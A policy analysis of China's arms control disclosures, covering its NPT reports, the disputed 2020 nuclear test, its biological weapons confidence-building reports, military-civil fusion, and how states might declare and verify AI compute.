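Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the conference president gave up on a final document chiefly because the United States and Iran could not agree on a sentence about Iran. China was therefore not mainly responsible for the failure. The last draft, which was not adopted, provided for structured discussions of the five nuclear-weapon states' reports at the next conference, in 2031. Flatoff and Kimball also write that all five states, including China, had worked together to remove more specific disarmament commitments from the text.

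### Less openness elsewhere

The gap in disclosure between China and the other nuclear-weapon states has narrowed since 2022, mostly because the others have disclosed less. In 2010 the United States published its total stockpile, 5,113 warheads as of September 2009, along with yearly totals back to 1962. It released its most recent total, for September 2023, in 2024. In May 2026, Yeaw cited that figure as evidence of American transparency, though it was more than two and a half years old.

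In 2010 Britain disclosed both a ceiling for its total stockpile, 225 warheads, and the number available for use, fewer than 160. Its 2022 report gave only a ceiling. France recently decided to stop giving even a ceiling, according to Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), an arms control newsletter.

Russia's 2026 report contains detailed figures on its arsenal, which its 2022 report did not, but the figures date from 2022. In 2023 Russia suspended New START, the treaty under which it exchanged data and inspections with the United States, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Russia also says in the 2026 report that more transparency does not reliably reduce risk and can increase it, which is close to China's position.

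These reversals support the verification researchers' view that voluntary disclosure is fragile in any country. They also weaken, at least for now, the sceptics' argument that China's silence is a sign of unusual bad faith. China's record still differs, because it has given the conferences no figure at all, while the other, Western-style disclosures are now out of date or incomplete.

### Nuclear testing

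In its report, China also responds indirectly to the American accusation that it secretly tested a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. It writes that it has kept to its moratorium on testing and done nothing contrary to the test ban treaty. It also stresses its support for the treaty's monitoring network, for which it agreed to host 11 stations and a laboratory. It says it has built all of these except one station in Beijing, which still has no site. The treaty organisation has certified six stations, and two more began the process in October 2025. China has been the organisation's second-largest funder since 2020.

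This is substantial cooperation, but it does not settle the dispute, because the network was not designed to identify explosions as small as the alleged one. According to Liang, the State Department had already judged in August 2019 that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" in 2018, though it did not find a violation. The department made its first direct accusation in February 2026, and Yeaw added that the alleged test had a magnitude of about 2.75.

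The signal NORSAR found matched the time Yeaw gave. Its compression waves were strong relative to its shear waves, as expected from an explosion, which pushes outwards in all directions. But earthquakes can show the same pattern, especially when only one good station records them, and NORSAR could not locate the event precisely. Records from Chinese seismometers closer to the test site might help to locate it, if China released them.

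A 2012 study by the US National Academies, which Liang cites, found that nuclear explosions below 100 tons could help with safety tests and simple low-yield weapons. Tests between 100 and 1,000 tons could help a country improve its warhead designs. The State Department alleges that China has prepared for tests of hundreds of tons.

Some proposals aim to check what the monitoring network might miss. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US nuclear weapons agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China use radiation detectors to observe each other's subcritical experiments, which produce no self-sustaining chain reaction (Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30*). In May 2026 the United States, Britain and France endorsed confidence-building measures to make tests of any size easier to detect. Such visits could show whether a particular experiment complied with the ban, but they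 would come too late to establish what happened in June 2020.

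## Biological weapons confidence-building reports

China has submitted a confidence-building report on its biological activities every year since 1989. Like the civil plutonium reports that China abandoned, these reports are only politically binding, so China has kept up a disclosure that no treaty requires. It is much less clear whether the reports are complete. The United States believes they omit an old weapons programme and recent research on marine toxins, but it has published no evidence that outsiders can check, and the reporting forms may not cover the toxin research.

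### China's filing record

The exchange of confidence-building reports began in 1987. China had joined the BWC in November 1984 but missed the first two rounds. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, states that China has filed a report every year since 1989. The U.S. State Department, which has no reason to favor China, confirms this up to 2024.

Most members have filed less regularly than China. Daniel Feakes, who heads the support unit in Geneva, told members in August 2025 that 63 states had filed in each of the past six years and 35 had never filed, according to the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), a transcript of the meeting. The BWC has 189 members, so only about a third have matched China's regularity even over those six years. Participation is improving, though, with 106 filings in 2023 and a record 113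 in 2024, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), a report by the British analyst Richard Guthrie.

China also says, in a white paper reprinted by China Daily, that it has filed its reports "in full and on time". The American account gives only the years in which China filed, so it supports the claim that China files regularly but not that it files on time. Many governments miss the April deadline and still count as having filed, because the United Nations accepts late reports. UNODA's *How to submit* advises governments that filing late is "much better" than not filing. In 2025, 67 states met the deadline, up from 39 in 2020.

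It is unclear whether China lets the public read any of its reports. Restricting them would be normal, since governments restricted 65 percent of the reports they had filed by August 2025. *BWC confidence-building measures*, a 2024 Johns Hopkins University study by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, counted 31 public reports out of 104 for 2023. The United States filed both a public and a restricted version that year. Other member governments can read restricted reports, so the State Department knows what China has reported.

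### What China says it reports

The Chinese foreign ministry says the reports mainly cover disease outbreaks, laboratories at the highest safety level, national laws, biological defence programmes, scientific publications and vaccine factories. These subjects match all of the six forms except Form F, which covers past offensive and defensive programmes. The ministry's list ends with "etc.", so China may fill in Form F too, but if it does, it has not used it to admit to an offensive programme.

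The ministry does not name any institutions in its summary, so we cannot tell from it whether the reports include military institutes. Some indirect evidence suggests that they do. China reports on biological defence, which is often military work, and its defence ministry is one of the agencies that carry out the treaty. The State Department also complains that Russia has never revealed any of its defence ministry's sites, but makes no such complaint about China. It probably would have if China's reports had included no military laboratories. This evidence does not show that China lists all of them.

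### The American findings

The State Department's April 2025 report, which covers 2024, appears to be the latest public edition, although American law requires one every year. Its language on China varies a lot in strength.

| Subject | American wording | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s | The United States "assesses" that China had one | Firm judgement, with no stated confidence level |
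| Production of biological weapons at Beijing and Lingbao | "Historical information suggests" it | Tentative judgement |
| Ricin, botulinum toxins, anthrax, cholera, plague and tularemia | China "reportedly weaponized" them | Unattributed report |
| Elimination of the old programme | The United States lacks "sufficient information to determine" this | No conclusion |
| Military research on toxins | It "raises concerns" about compliance | Suspicion, short of a violation |
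| Use of AI in work related to biological weapons | China "probably is capable" of it, with public tools | Judgement about ability |

Reporting a past programme is a political promise, while eliminating it is a legal duty under Article II of the treaty. Members added the form for reporting past programmes only in 1991, so China's first few reports could not have included it. Article I bans developing or keeping biological agents and toxins without a peaceful justification. If China's programme continued into the late 1980s, China violated Article I for several years after joining, but the department does not make a formal finding of a past violation.

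All the findings about the past depend on whether the programme existed. If it did not, China had nothing to report or eliminate. The complaint about toxins could be right either way.

### Weaknesses in the American case

China's foreign ministry writes that China "has always implemented all its obligations" under the treaty, but does not discuss Lingbao, marine toxins or the American reports. This general denial gives outsiders little evidence to assess, although a government that never had a programme would also find it hard to prove that it had none.

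The United States could more easily publish its evidence. Its public report gives no documents, photographs or witness accounts of the two sites, and says that some findings may appear only in classified annexes. The classified evidence may be good, but the State Department's past claims about China's chemical weapons are a reason for caution. It alleged undeclared facilities in 2003 and then in 2011 accepted China's account of its past.

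The report also gets a basic fact wrong when it places production at the two sites "prior to China signing the BWC in 1972". China did not sign the treaty when it opened for signature that year, and the same passage correctly states that China became a member in 1984. The error does not show that the claim about the sites is wrong, but it is surprising in a text that the Director of National Intelligence has to approve.

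The wording also changes between editions. According to The Washington Times (2022), that year's report dated the offensive work to 1987, while the 2025 report says "at least the late 1980s". The 2022 edition says China "continued to engage in" activities with both civil and military uses. The 2025 finding says it "previously engaged" in activities that could help make biological weapons, yet a later passage describes such research by military medical institutions in 2024. The Washington Times (2021) reported another "slight but significant change" between the 2020 and 2021 editions and took it as a sign that intelligence agencies had settled some of their questions. That may be right, but the 2025 report does not explain its changes, so readers cannot tell whether they reflect new evidence or just redrafting.

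Press accounts can make the case against China sound stronger than it is. The Washington Times (2020) described China's research as "clandestine", a word that does not appear in the 2025 findings on China. In 2025 the paper wrote that China's military "is using artificial intelligence as part of the effort", but the published American judgement is only that China could probably use such tools.

#### Do the forms ask for toxin research?

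Marine toxins are poisons made by sea life such as algae and cone snails. Doctors study them as possible painkillers, and food inspectors test shellfish for them. The State Department writes that Chinese organisations have also been conducting and directing military research on these toxins, and that China's reports leave out institutions that "identify, test, and characterize diverse families of potent toxins".

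Suppose a Chinese naval hospital purifies a shellfish toxin to develop an antidote. A toxin cannot multiply or spread from person to person, so the work does not need a laboratory at the highest safety level, and the hospital would probably not appear in the part of the report about such laboratories. China should declare the work under biological defence if it counts the antidote as protection against weapons, but could reasonably leave it out if it sees the work as ordinary medicine. Shearer and colleagues found that governments disagree about what counts as biological defence. Several experts they interviewed also pointed out that scientists can do high-risk research in less secure laboratories, which the forms may miss.

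If the research is military, as the United States believes, the case for listing it is stronger. Members set up the exchange to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", so a government that wanted to reassure others would list borderline work even if the forms did not clearly require it. China seems to have chosen a narrower reading, which is consistent with either hiding weapons research or a ministry reporting only what is clearly required.

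### Russia, Iran and North Korea

| State | Reports filed | Gaps, according to the United States | American finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Every year since 1989 | Past programme; marine toxin research | Concerns |
| Russia | Every year since 1987, by its own account | Military sites; much of the Soviet programme | Violation; has an offensive programme |
| Iran | Only 2016 and 2021 since 2011 | Both reports incomplete | Concerns |
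| North Korea | One, in 1990 | Nothing declared in 1990; no reports since | Violation; has an offensive programme |

Russia has filed reports for even longer than China, but the United States accuses it of much worse conduct. The Soviet Union filed its first report in 1987, and in April 1992 President Boris Yeltsin confirmed that the Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme. It had filed reports for several years while concealing much of what they were supposed to reveal. China deserves credit for reporting regularly, but this is very weak evidence that its reports are complete.

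The U.S. State Department also writes that Russia always reports "nothing new to declare" about its biological defence research, while it spends millions of dollars renovating a military institute at Sergiyev Posad that once turned viruses into weapons. Russia told the August 2025 meeting that its reports contain more than the forms require. China's alleged omissions are narrower, and the United States does not accuse China of having an offensive programme today.

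Iran's case suggests that the American findings depend little on whether a country files. Iran has filed twice since 2011 and China every year, yet the department puts both in the category of "concerns". It does say that consistent and complete Iranian reports might help clarify what Iran is doing.

### How complete other states' reports are

Nobody has measured how complete the reports are, because nobody checks them. The best available evidence is expert opinion. Between May 2023 and January 2024, Shearer's team interviewed 53 experts, 38 of whom worked on or with national delegations to the BWC. Many worried about false or missing information, deliberate or otherwise. Some thought governments were unlikely to report anything incriminating, or anything that others could not find elsewhere. The study names most of its interviewees but does not attribute remarks to them, which probably made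 interviewees more candid. It did not compare any country's report with the facts.

Many omissions are probably innocent. Officials in small countries may not know which laboratories are relevant, and may lack the legal power to demand information from them. Key terms also vary between translations. These explanations apply less to China, which has a standing group of agencies for the treaty and more than 35 years of practice.

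An incomplete report is also unlikely to attract much attention. At a workshop in late 2024, the support unit surveyed about 60 officials who handle the treaty for their governments. It found that 29 percent never read other states' reports, 30 percent hardly ever did, and only 7 percent read them regularly. A government that finds a gap has no formal procedure for following it up. The verification researchers would expect such a system to produce incomplete reports from many countries, and the interviews support that expectation.

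China's own conduct would fit the researchers' view well if the United States is right about the biological programme. Under the CWC, China admitted to a small past chemical weapons programme, which inspectors might have uncovered anyway, but it would have hidden a biological programme that nobody could inspect.

Another possible explanation is that China could declare its chemical weapons facilities without admitting a violation, since by its own account it had destroyed them before it ratified the CWC. A biological programme that continued after 1984 would have been illegal, so reporting it would have meant admitting a violation. The comparison also depends on an American claim that outsiders cannot confirm.

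### Missed meetings with the United States

American and Chinese officials planned to discuss the biological concerns by video in 2020, because the pandemic had made travel difficult. China did not attend, citing unspecified technical problems. This was its first refusal in four years, and it refused again the following year. Some of these meetings may also have been the chemical treaty talks that China postponed in 2020 and early 2022.

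The refusals are weak evidence about China's laboratories. Technical problems do not convincingly explain missing a video call two years in a row, and a government with good answers would have lost little by attending. But a government that thought the accusations were made in bad faith might also have stayed away, especially with relations as poor as they were in 2020.

The United States can also question China under Article V of the BWC, which obliges members to consult each other to resolve problems, but the department does not report doing so in 2024. American diplomats instead raised China's interest in toxins that November at the yearly conference of CWC members.

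Unofficial contacts have gone better. In a joint statement, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and a Chinese arms control association reported "significant agreement" between American and Chinese participants about biological risks (NTI and CACDA, 2026). The statement calls first for cooperation to stop terrorists and other non-state groups from misusing biology. Both governments want to prevent such misuse, which makes it much easier to discuss than their own military research.

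### China's position on verification

China supports a verification system for the BWC. Its foreign ministry regrets that the 1990s negotiations failed, and China has submitted a working paper calling such a system "the most effective way to ensure compliance and build mutual trust". The United States has been less enthusiastic about binding rules. At talks in August 2026, its delegates raised questions about the words "legally-binding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

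China's support for inspections counts somewhat against the sceptics' view, because a government that intended to cheat would have little reason to ask for inspectors. They could reply that China risks nothing by supporting inspections while an agreement remains unlikely. The talks, which began in 2023, need consensus, and Russia and Iran have recently raised objections. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) describes how Russia's procedural objections cut the members' yearly meeting to one day in December 2025. At that meeting, the United States held a discussion of President Trump's proposal to use AI in verifying the treaty, but left many details unresolved.

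By late August 2026, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on about 93.5 percent of the working group's draft report, including the whole section on CBM reports. They have scheduled their last session for 7 to 11 December. Even a successful session would not start laboratory inspections. On verification, the draft mainly lists what a further working group would discuss, and delegates were still arguing over whether the result could be legally binding.

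China's support would be more convincing if it accepted inspections of particular military laboratories, because that would be a real concession. It could do this without waiting for a treaty. At the August 2025 meeting, Germany suggested adding voluntary laboratory visits to the yearly reports. Some members see voluntary measures as a distraction from a binding system, and China may share that view. But China already admits OPCW inspectors to an army institute that makes chemical warfare agents for defensive research, so it knows how to show foreigners a sensitive laboratory. Inviting visitors to one of the military medical institutes that study toxins would do more to ease American doubts than another yearly report.

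## Does the line between civil and military explain the pattern?

Two factors predict China's conduct better than the line between civil and military: whether a treaty legally requires the declaration, and how much the information would be worth to a rival. The common summary that China declares civil matters fully and military matters hardly at all is about right for phosgene plants and nuclear warheads, but wrong in several other cases. China declares army laboratories that make chemical warfare agents, and it has stopped reporting its civil plutonium.

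### The record in one table

Strategic value here means how much the information would have helped a rival or damaged China at the time. The ratings are rough judgements, and they have to rest on facts such as the size of a stock. Rating something as valuable because China hid it would make the argument circular.

| Item | Civil or military | Binding | Inspected | Strategic value at the time | China's conduct |
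|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical industry | Civil | Legally | Yes | Low | Declares on time, admits inspectors |
| Former chemical weapons programme | Military | Legally | Probably only after destruction | Low | Declared |
| Army chemical defence laboratories | Military | Legally | Yes | Moderate | Declares, admits inspectors |
| Yearly report on chemical defence | Military | Legally | No | Moderate | Filed every year since 2002 |
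| Abandoned Japanese chemical weapons | Military, but Japan's | Legally | Yes | Very low | Declares, hosts inspectors |
| Nuclear plants on the safeguards list | Civil | Legally, once listed | If the IAEA selects them | Mostly low | Offers 30 plants |
| New enrichment and reprocessing plants | Civil, with possible military use | No duty to list | No | High | Apparently leaves them off the list |
| Civil plutonium up to 2016 | Civil | Politically | No | Low | Reported |
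| Civil plutonium since 2017 | Civil | Politically | No | Rising | Stopped reporting |
| Nuclear arsenal | Military | Politically | No | Very high | Describes doctrine, gives no warhead numbers |
| Missile launch notices to Russia | Military | Legally | No | Moderate | Extended the agreement in 2020 |
| Reports to the UN arms register | Military | Politically | No | Low | Suspended in the late 1990s, resumed in 2007 |
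| Yearly biological report | Both | Politically | No | Mostly low | Filed every year since 1989 |
| Alleged past biological weapons programme | Military | Politically, as to reporting | No | High, because of the legal consequences | Not reported, if it existed |
| Military research on marine toxins | Military | Politically, if the forms cover it | No | Unknown | Not reported, according to the United States |

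At most six of the 15 rows fit the common summary: the chemical industry, the listed nuclear plants, the early plutonium reports, the nuclear arsenal and the two American allegations about biology. The listed nuclear plants fit only loosely, because the list covers less than half of China's power reactors.

The arsenal is the clearest case of military secrecy, but that secrecy is a poor sign of what China intends. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, points out that China has long kept its arsenal secret and that dropping the secrecy could mean a move away from a defensive posture. China has remained secretive as its small arsenal has grown much larger.

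The army laboratories are the best evidence against the summary, because they are active military sites that foreign inspectors visit. The former chemical weapons programme is weaker evidence, since China had already closed it. The Japanese shells hardly count, because any embarrassment falls on Japan. As another military example, China's State Council Information Office says in its white paper that China routinely reports to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, which covers transfers of weapons between states. But the other party to a sale already knows about it, so the report reveals less than a count of China's own weapons would. China also suspended these reports in the late 1990s, in protest at the United States listing its own arms sales to Taiwan, and resumed them only in 2007.

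On the civil side, the plutonium reports and the missing enrichment plants both contradict the summary. Replacing "military" with "sensitive" would make it fit, since civil plutonium and enrichment have obvious military uses. The explanation would then be strategic value, and who owns the plant would hardly matter.

### Five rival explanations

China might be responding to legal duty, inspection, the rising value of the information, whether other powers accept the same treatment, or the interests of the agency that files the declarations. The chemical industry has the longest record of inspections, but that record does not show which of these factors matters, because all five favor disclosure there. The duty is legal, inspectors check compliance, the information has little military value, every member has the same obligations, and the ministry in charge has staff for the job. Comparing pairs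 of cases that differ in only a few ways is more useful.

| Comparison | What was alike | What differed | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil plutonium before and after 2017 | The promise, the agency, the lack of inspectors | Likely size of the stock, growth of the arsenal, relations with Washington | Rising value |
| Plutonium and biological reports since 2017 | Politically binding, no inspectors, same relations with Washington | Subject, agency | Rising value or agency |
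| Plutonium report and Additional Protocol declarations in 2018 | Nuclear subject, sent to the IAEA | Legal force, content | Legal duty or rising value |
| Army chemical laboratories and chemical defence report | Military subject, same treaty | Inspectors check only the laboratories | Legal duty, since China files both |
| Former chemical and alleged biological programmes | Old weapons work | Inspection, legal consequences of admitting it | Inspection or fear of admitting a violation |

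#### Legal duty and inspection

A legal duty to report is a good predictor of whether China files at all. China stopped reporting on plutonium, and for years it sent nothing to the UN arms register, but no treaty required either report. In 2018, when the first missing plutonium report was due, China still sent the IAEA declarations under its legally binding Additional Protocol, so it had evidently not stopped dealing with the agency.

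But China also published its plutonium stock for about two decades without a legal duty, and it has submitted biological reports for even longer. The legal status of the plutonium promise was the same before and after 2017, so it cannot explain why China stopped when it did. More likely, China had some other reason to stop, and the lack of a legal duty made it easier. By contrast, stopping its chemical declarations would violate a treaty with 192 other members.

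The effect of inspection is harder to test, because inspectors in China go only where a legally binding agreement lets them. The chemical defence report and the missile notices show that China will file under a legal duty even without inspectors. But the main purpose of inspection is to make declarations complete and correct, and these filings are little evidence of whether China's declarations would be so without it. Outsiders can see when China files the defence report but not what it leaves out.

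#### Rising strategic value

Of the five, only rising value readily explains why the plutonium reports stopped when they did. The pilot reprocessing plant was probably about to produce much more plutonium, and fast reactors that could make weapon-grade plutonium were on the way. The Institute for Science and International Security's *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons* estimates that one CFR-600 reactor could make 130 to 165 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year, which is enough for about 37 to 47 warheads at 3.5 kg each.

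This does not mean that China built the reactors for weapons. Pavel Podvig, a nuclear analyst at a UN research institute in Geneva, told The Japan Times (2023) that the programme could be "purely civilian", but that the end of the reports made him nervous. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Is Russia Helping China Expand Its Nuclear Weapons Program?* is also cautious about treating the halt in reporting as direct evidence of military plans.

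Other governments have stopped reporting when the information became more sensitive. Armenia used to provide yearly data on its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a politically binding exchange among European and other states. According to the U.S. State Department, Armenia last provided data for January 2020 and has since announced a delay every year because of its conflict with Azerbaijan. Unlike Armenia, China has not given a reason for its missing plutonium reports.

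Worsening relations with the United States in the same years could also explain why China stopped reporting its plutonium, which weakens this explanation. China had earlier suspended its voluntary reports to the arms register in a dispute with Washington over Taiwan. That protest had a specific, public target, though, and no similar protest is known for plutonium. China also kept filing its biological reports, although hostility could have affected plutonium reporting more.

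#### Equal treatment

Chinese officials often justify secrecy by pointing to inequality between the powers. Lo reported in the South China Morning Post that Fu Cong, then head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, said in a 2020 interview that American hostility meant China had to keep some ambiguity about its arsenal. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* notes that China called the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests a "big fraud" meant to protect the existing nuclear powers, and that the view of arms control as a trick still shapes Chinese policy.

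Some broader evidence supports the idea that equality matters. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification, using measures such as how far inspectors can go and whether inspections are automatic. START I and New START, both between Washington and Moscow, scored 59 and 57, while the BWC scored 19. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored only about 14 points higher on average than the others. *Trust but Quantify* concluded that political symmetry explained the strongest systems better than danger alone did.

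Their scores depend on weights they chose during a two-day research event, and the scores measure what agreements provide for, not whether states comply. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran also fits the conclusion badly, because it scored high, at 49, although only Iran had to open its nuclear programme to the deal's special inspections. Strong pressure on one side can apparently produce strict verification too.

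Equal treatment explains China's good conduct under the CWC, and perhaps its missile launch notices. Russia has far more warheads than China, yet both accepted the same duty to announce launches. China can therefore accept the same duties as a country with a larger arsenal, at least when the information it shares does not reveal how many weapons it has.

The explanation fails for plutonium. China and eight other states made the same promise, and only China stopped keeping it. If China felt that the guidelines treated it unfairly, it must have come to that view after twenty years, and a larger plutonium stock is a plausible reason.

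#### The agency that files

Different parts of the Chinese government handle the three yearly reports. The industry ministry runs the chemical system, the atomic energy authority was responsible for the plutonium figures, and the foreign ministry is the national contact point for the BWC. Diplomats have an interest in a good filing record because other governments raise the subject with them. An authority that promotes nuclear power gains less from publishing a plutonium stock figure and may have to answer awkward questions about it.

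This fits the fact that the biological reports continued and the plutonium reports stopped. But the atomic energy authority had the same interests in 2010, when it was still filing. The foreign ministry also writes the NPT reports, which contain no warhead numbers, so writing a report does not give it control over military information. Nobody outside the government knows whether the atomic energy authority decided to stop, or whether the armed forces or the party leadership told it to. If they told it to, the agency's own interests mattered much less.

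### Military–civil fusion

All of this assumes that outsiders can tell a civil activity from a military one. China's policy of military–civil fusion makes that harder, though its main aims are different. The civil economy and the armed forces share technology, people and facilities so that the military can use commercial advances and its suppliers face more competition. Deng Xiaoping began an earlier version in 1978 that encouraged military factories to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present term in 2007, and Xi Jinping made fusion a national strategy in 2015.

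American officials have often described military-civil fusion as compulsory. In 2020 the Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, said that Chinese companies "must" share technology with the military "under penalty of law". If fusion usually worked that way, almost any Chinese laboratory or factory could count as a military site. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), published by the American think tank CNAS, notes that officials in the first Trump administration used fusion to justify a broad range of policies.

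Kania (2023) told a US congressional commission that the Chinese state could force companies to hand over technology but was unlikely to do so systematically. She said policy relied mainly on incentives, and she expected the share of technology companies working actively with the military to stay limited in the near term. In *Modernizing a giant*, Dupont-Sinhsattanak (2025) used financial data from listed companies and found that military-civil fusion had gradually let private firms into the defence industry, while state firms kept their advantages.

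The best evidence on AI comes from military contracts. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. Eleven of the 15 most frequent winners were state firms or research institutions with defence ties. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were firms that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those firms were founded after 2010.

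These figures fit badly with both Pompeo's picture and the idea of a sealed-off defence industry. Thousands of organisations bid for the work, which would be odd if the state could simply order them to do it. The sums were also small, with the 2,090 contracts with published values totalling $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. But the data leave out classified contracts, and many firms that report no state ownership probably have informal ties to the state.

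#### Why it blurs the line

Suppose a software firm in Hangzhou makes image recognition for shops, then wins a contract to sort photographs for the navy, and uses the same engineers and servers for both jobs. China might leave the firm out of a declaration of military sites because it is private, and out of a declaration of civil sites because it works for the navy. A data centre that rents computing time to civil and military customers would raise the same problem.

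The CWC largely avoids this problem in its industry declarations. The thresholds depend on the chemical and the amount, so a factory's duty to declare thiodiglycol does not depend on its customers. The plutonium guidelines are more vulnerable because they cover only civil material. A government could remove plutonium from its report by assigning it to the armed forces. China has not said it did this.

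Military-civil fusion may have contributed to the end of China's plutonium reports, but if so, its effect was limited to particular technologies. The party set up a central commission for fusion in 2017, the year of China's last report. If fusion had led China to treat civil industry in general as a military secret, chemical inspections should have declined too, but after the pandemic they were slightly more frequent than in 2016.

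#### A policy that China stopped naming

China now says much less about military-civil fusion. The outlines of its 2021 and 2026 five-year plans omit the term. The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024) found that listed companies had begun to obscure the name of a state fund that invests in technology with both civil and military uses.

*The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026), an article in The Diplomat, makes a good case that the policy survived. Provincial fusion commissions still have working offices, and a joint civilian and navy laboratory in Qingdao dropped "military-civil fusion" from its name but kept doing underwater military research. The article also warns that a subject's absence from Chinese official documents is almost no evidence about policy. That is too strong as a general rule, because it would leave no way to tell from the documents that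 a policy had ended. In this case, the working offices are much better evidence of whether the policy survived than the phrase's disappearance.

McFaul and colleagues say the reasons for the change are unclear but agree that the goals remain. *Back to the Future* (Cheung 2025) describes a newer, opaque policy called National Strategic Integration, which seeks deep links between civil and military systems and is still at an early stage. If the article in The Diplomat is right that American sanctions made the old phrase too damaging to keep using, then here, as in the plutonium case, China stopped publicising something once foreigners could use the information against it, and no treaty was involved.

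Fusion also makes the military disclose some of its plans, because it has to tell commercial firms what it wants to buy. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, a 2026 study from Georgetown University, found that the armed forces publish strikingly specific requests for sensitive AI systems, probably to attract bids from firms outside the traditional defence industry. For some AI work, outsiders may therefore learn more from procurement notices than from any official report to a foreign body.

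### The limits of so few cases

China stopped a yearly report in only two of the table's 15 rows, and the causes seem to differ. A political dispute explains the gap in the arms register reports, so the argument for rising value depends almost entirely on the plutonium reports. A single document from the atomic energy authority explaining why those reports stopped could overturn that argument.

The possible causes also overlap. An item can be civil or military, legally or politically binding, inspected or not, and high or low in value, and the table covers only about half of these 16 combinations. It has no clear case of inspectors checking something of high strategic value to China. The nearest is the enrichment plant under IAEA safeguards, but Russia probably supplied it and could have insisted on inspection. The record also has no legally binding declaration whose value to rivals rose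 sharply after China had agreed to it. Such a case would show whether China keeps a legal commitment when doing so becomes more harmful to its interests.

Confidentiality also limits the evidence, which is best on whether China files declarations and much weaker on whether they are complete. Legal duty may therefore look stronger than it is.

Most of the remaining evidence comes from the Chinese and American governments, and repetition can make it look more independent than it is. The Statesman, an Indian newspaper, reported the US Defense Department's concerns about Chinese toxin research. These closely match the State Department's concerns, but the two departments probably draw on much of the same intelligence. China's claims spread in a similar way. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* says that more than 500 OPCW inspections verified the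 end of China's old chemical weapons programme. That number matches China's count of visits to civil factories, and those visits could not have verified that the programme had ended.

Finally, the table can include only activities that somebody outside China knows about or suspects. A similar table for Iraq in 1990 would have missed its secret nuclear weapons programme.

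## What a declaration of AI compute would ask of China

No treaty requires China or any other state to declare its AI compute, and the current talks between the United States and China include no such proposal. But researchers have described in some detail what a state would declare and how others could check it. Chinese officials already collect part of this information for their own purposes. The information they lack, or would not want to share, is mostly what matters most to a rival, and the United States would be reluctant to reveal similar information.

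### What governments are discussing

China announced an AI dialogue with the United States after the two countries' leaders met in Beijing in May 2026. Washington at first made no matching statement, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. He Yadong, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, said the first talks took place in September as part of trade consultations. Later that month the two governments agreed to hold regular exchanges on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

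The agenda has grown a little since then. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

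None of this requires either government to count its chips. When the United States proposed the incident channel, it kept its export controls on chips out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Talks on a compute declaration could hardly avoid those controls, because they are a large part of why China's chip numbers are sensitive.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* is the closest thing to a proposal at the United Nations, though it gives the views of independent scientists, not a UN position. Under the system it describes, developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that supply computing power would check the notice before granting access. China would probably be more comfortable with a UN process than a purely American one,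 since its foreign ministry said in September, according to Xinhua, that the UN should have the central role in AI governance.

Researchers from both countries are also working on the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn AI governance goals into claims each side could check. They say finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing and contact with officials and industry.

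### What a state would declare

Three publications cover most of this topic: the UN brief, the 2025 Oxford Martin report by Harack and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. None of the publications contains a finished declaration form, so the list below combines their suggestions.

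| Item | How others could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, by type and number | Visits, cameras, chip makers' sales records | Chips that no record covers |
| Locations of data centres | Visits, satellite images, signals from the chips | Small or disguised sites |
| Owners and main users | Company records, interviews, whistleblowers | Subsidiaries and sublet capacity |
| Power use | Meters, grid records, satellite images | Shows the size of a site but not its purpose |
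| Large training runs | Advance notice, activity logs, repeating part of the work | Runs split among many sites |

#### Counting chips

The simplest check resembles an OPCW inspection. A state reports what each data centre holds, and inspectors visit, count the chips and look for signs of tampering. They then install cameras to make sure no declared chips are removed. MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart paper says these checks could start almost immediately, because they need access but no new technology.

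Inspectors could open a random sample of servers instead of every one. Suppose a site declares 2,500 servers with eight chips each, but 5 percent of the servers contain something else. If inspectors opened 60 servers at random, they would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that does not match the declaration.

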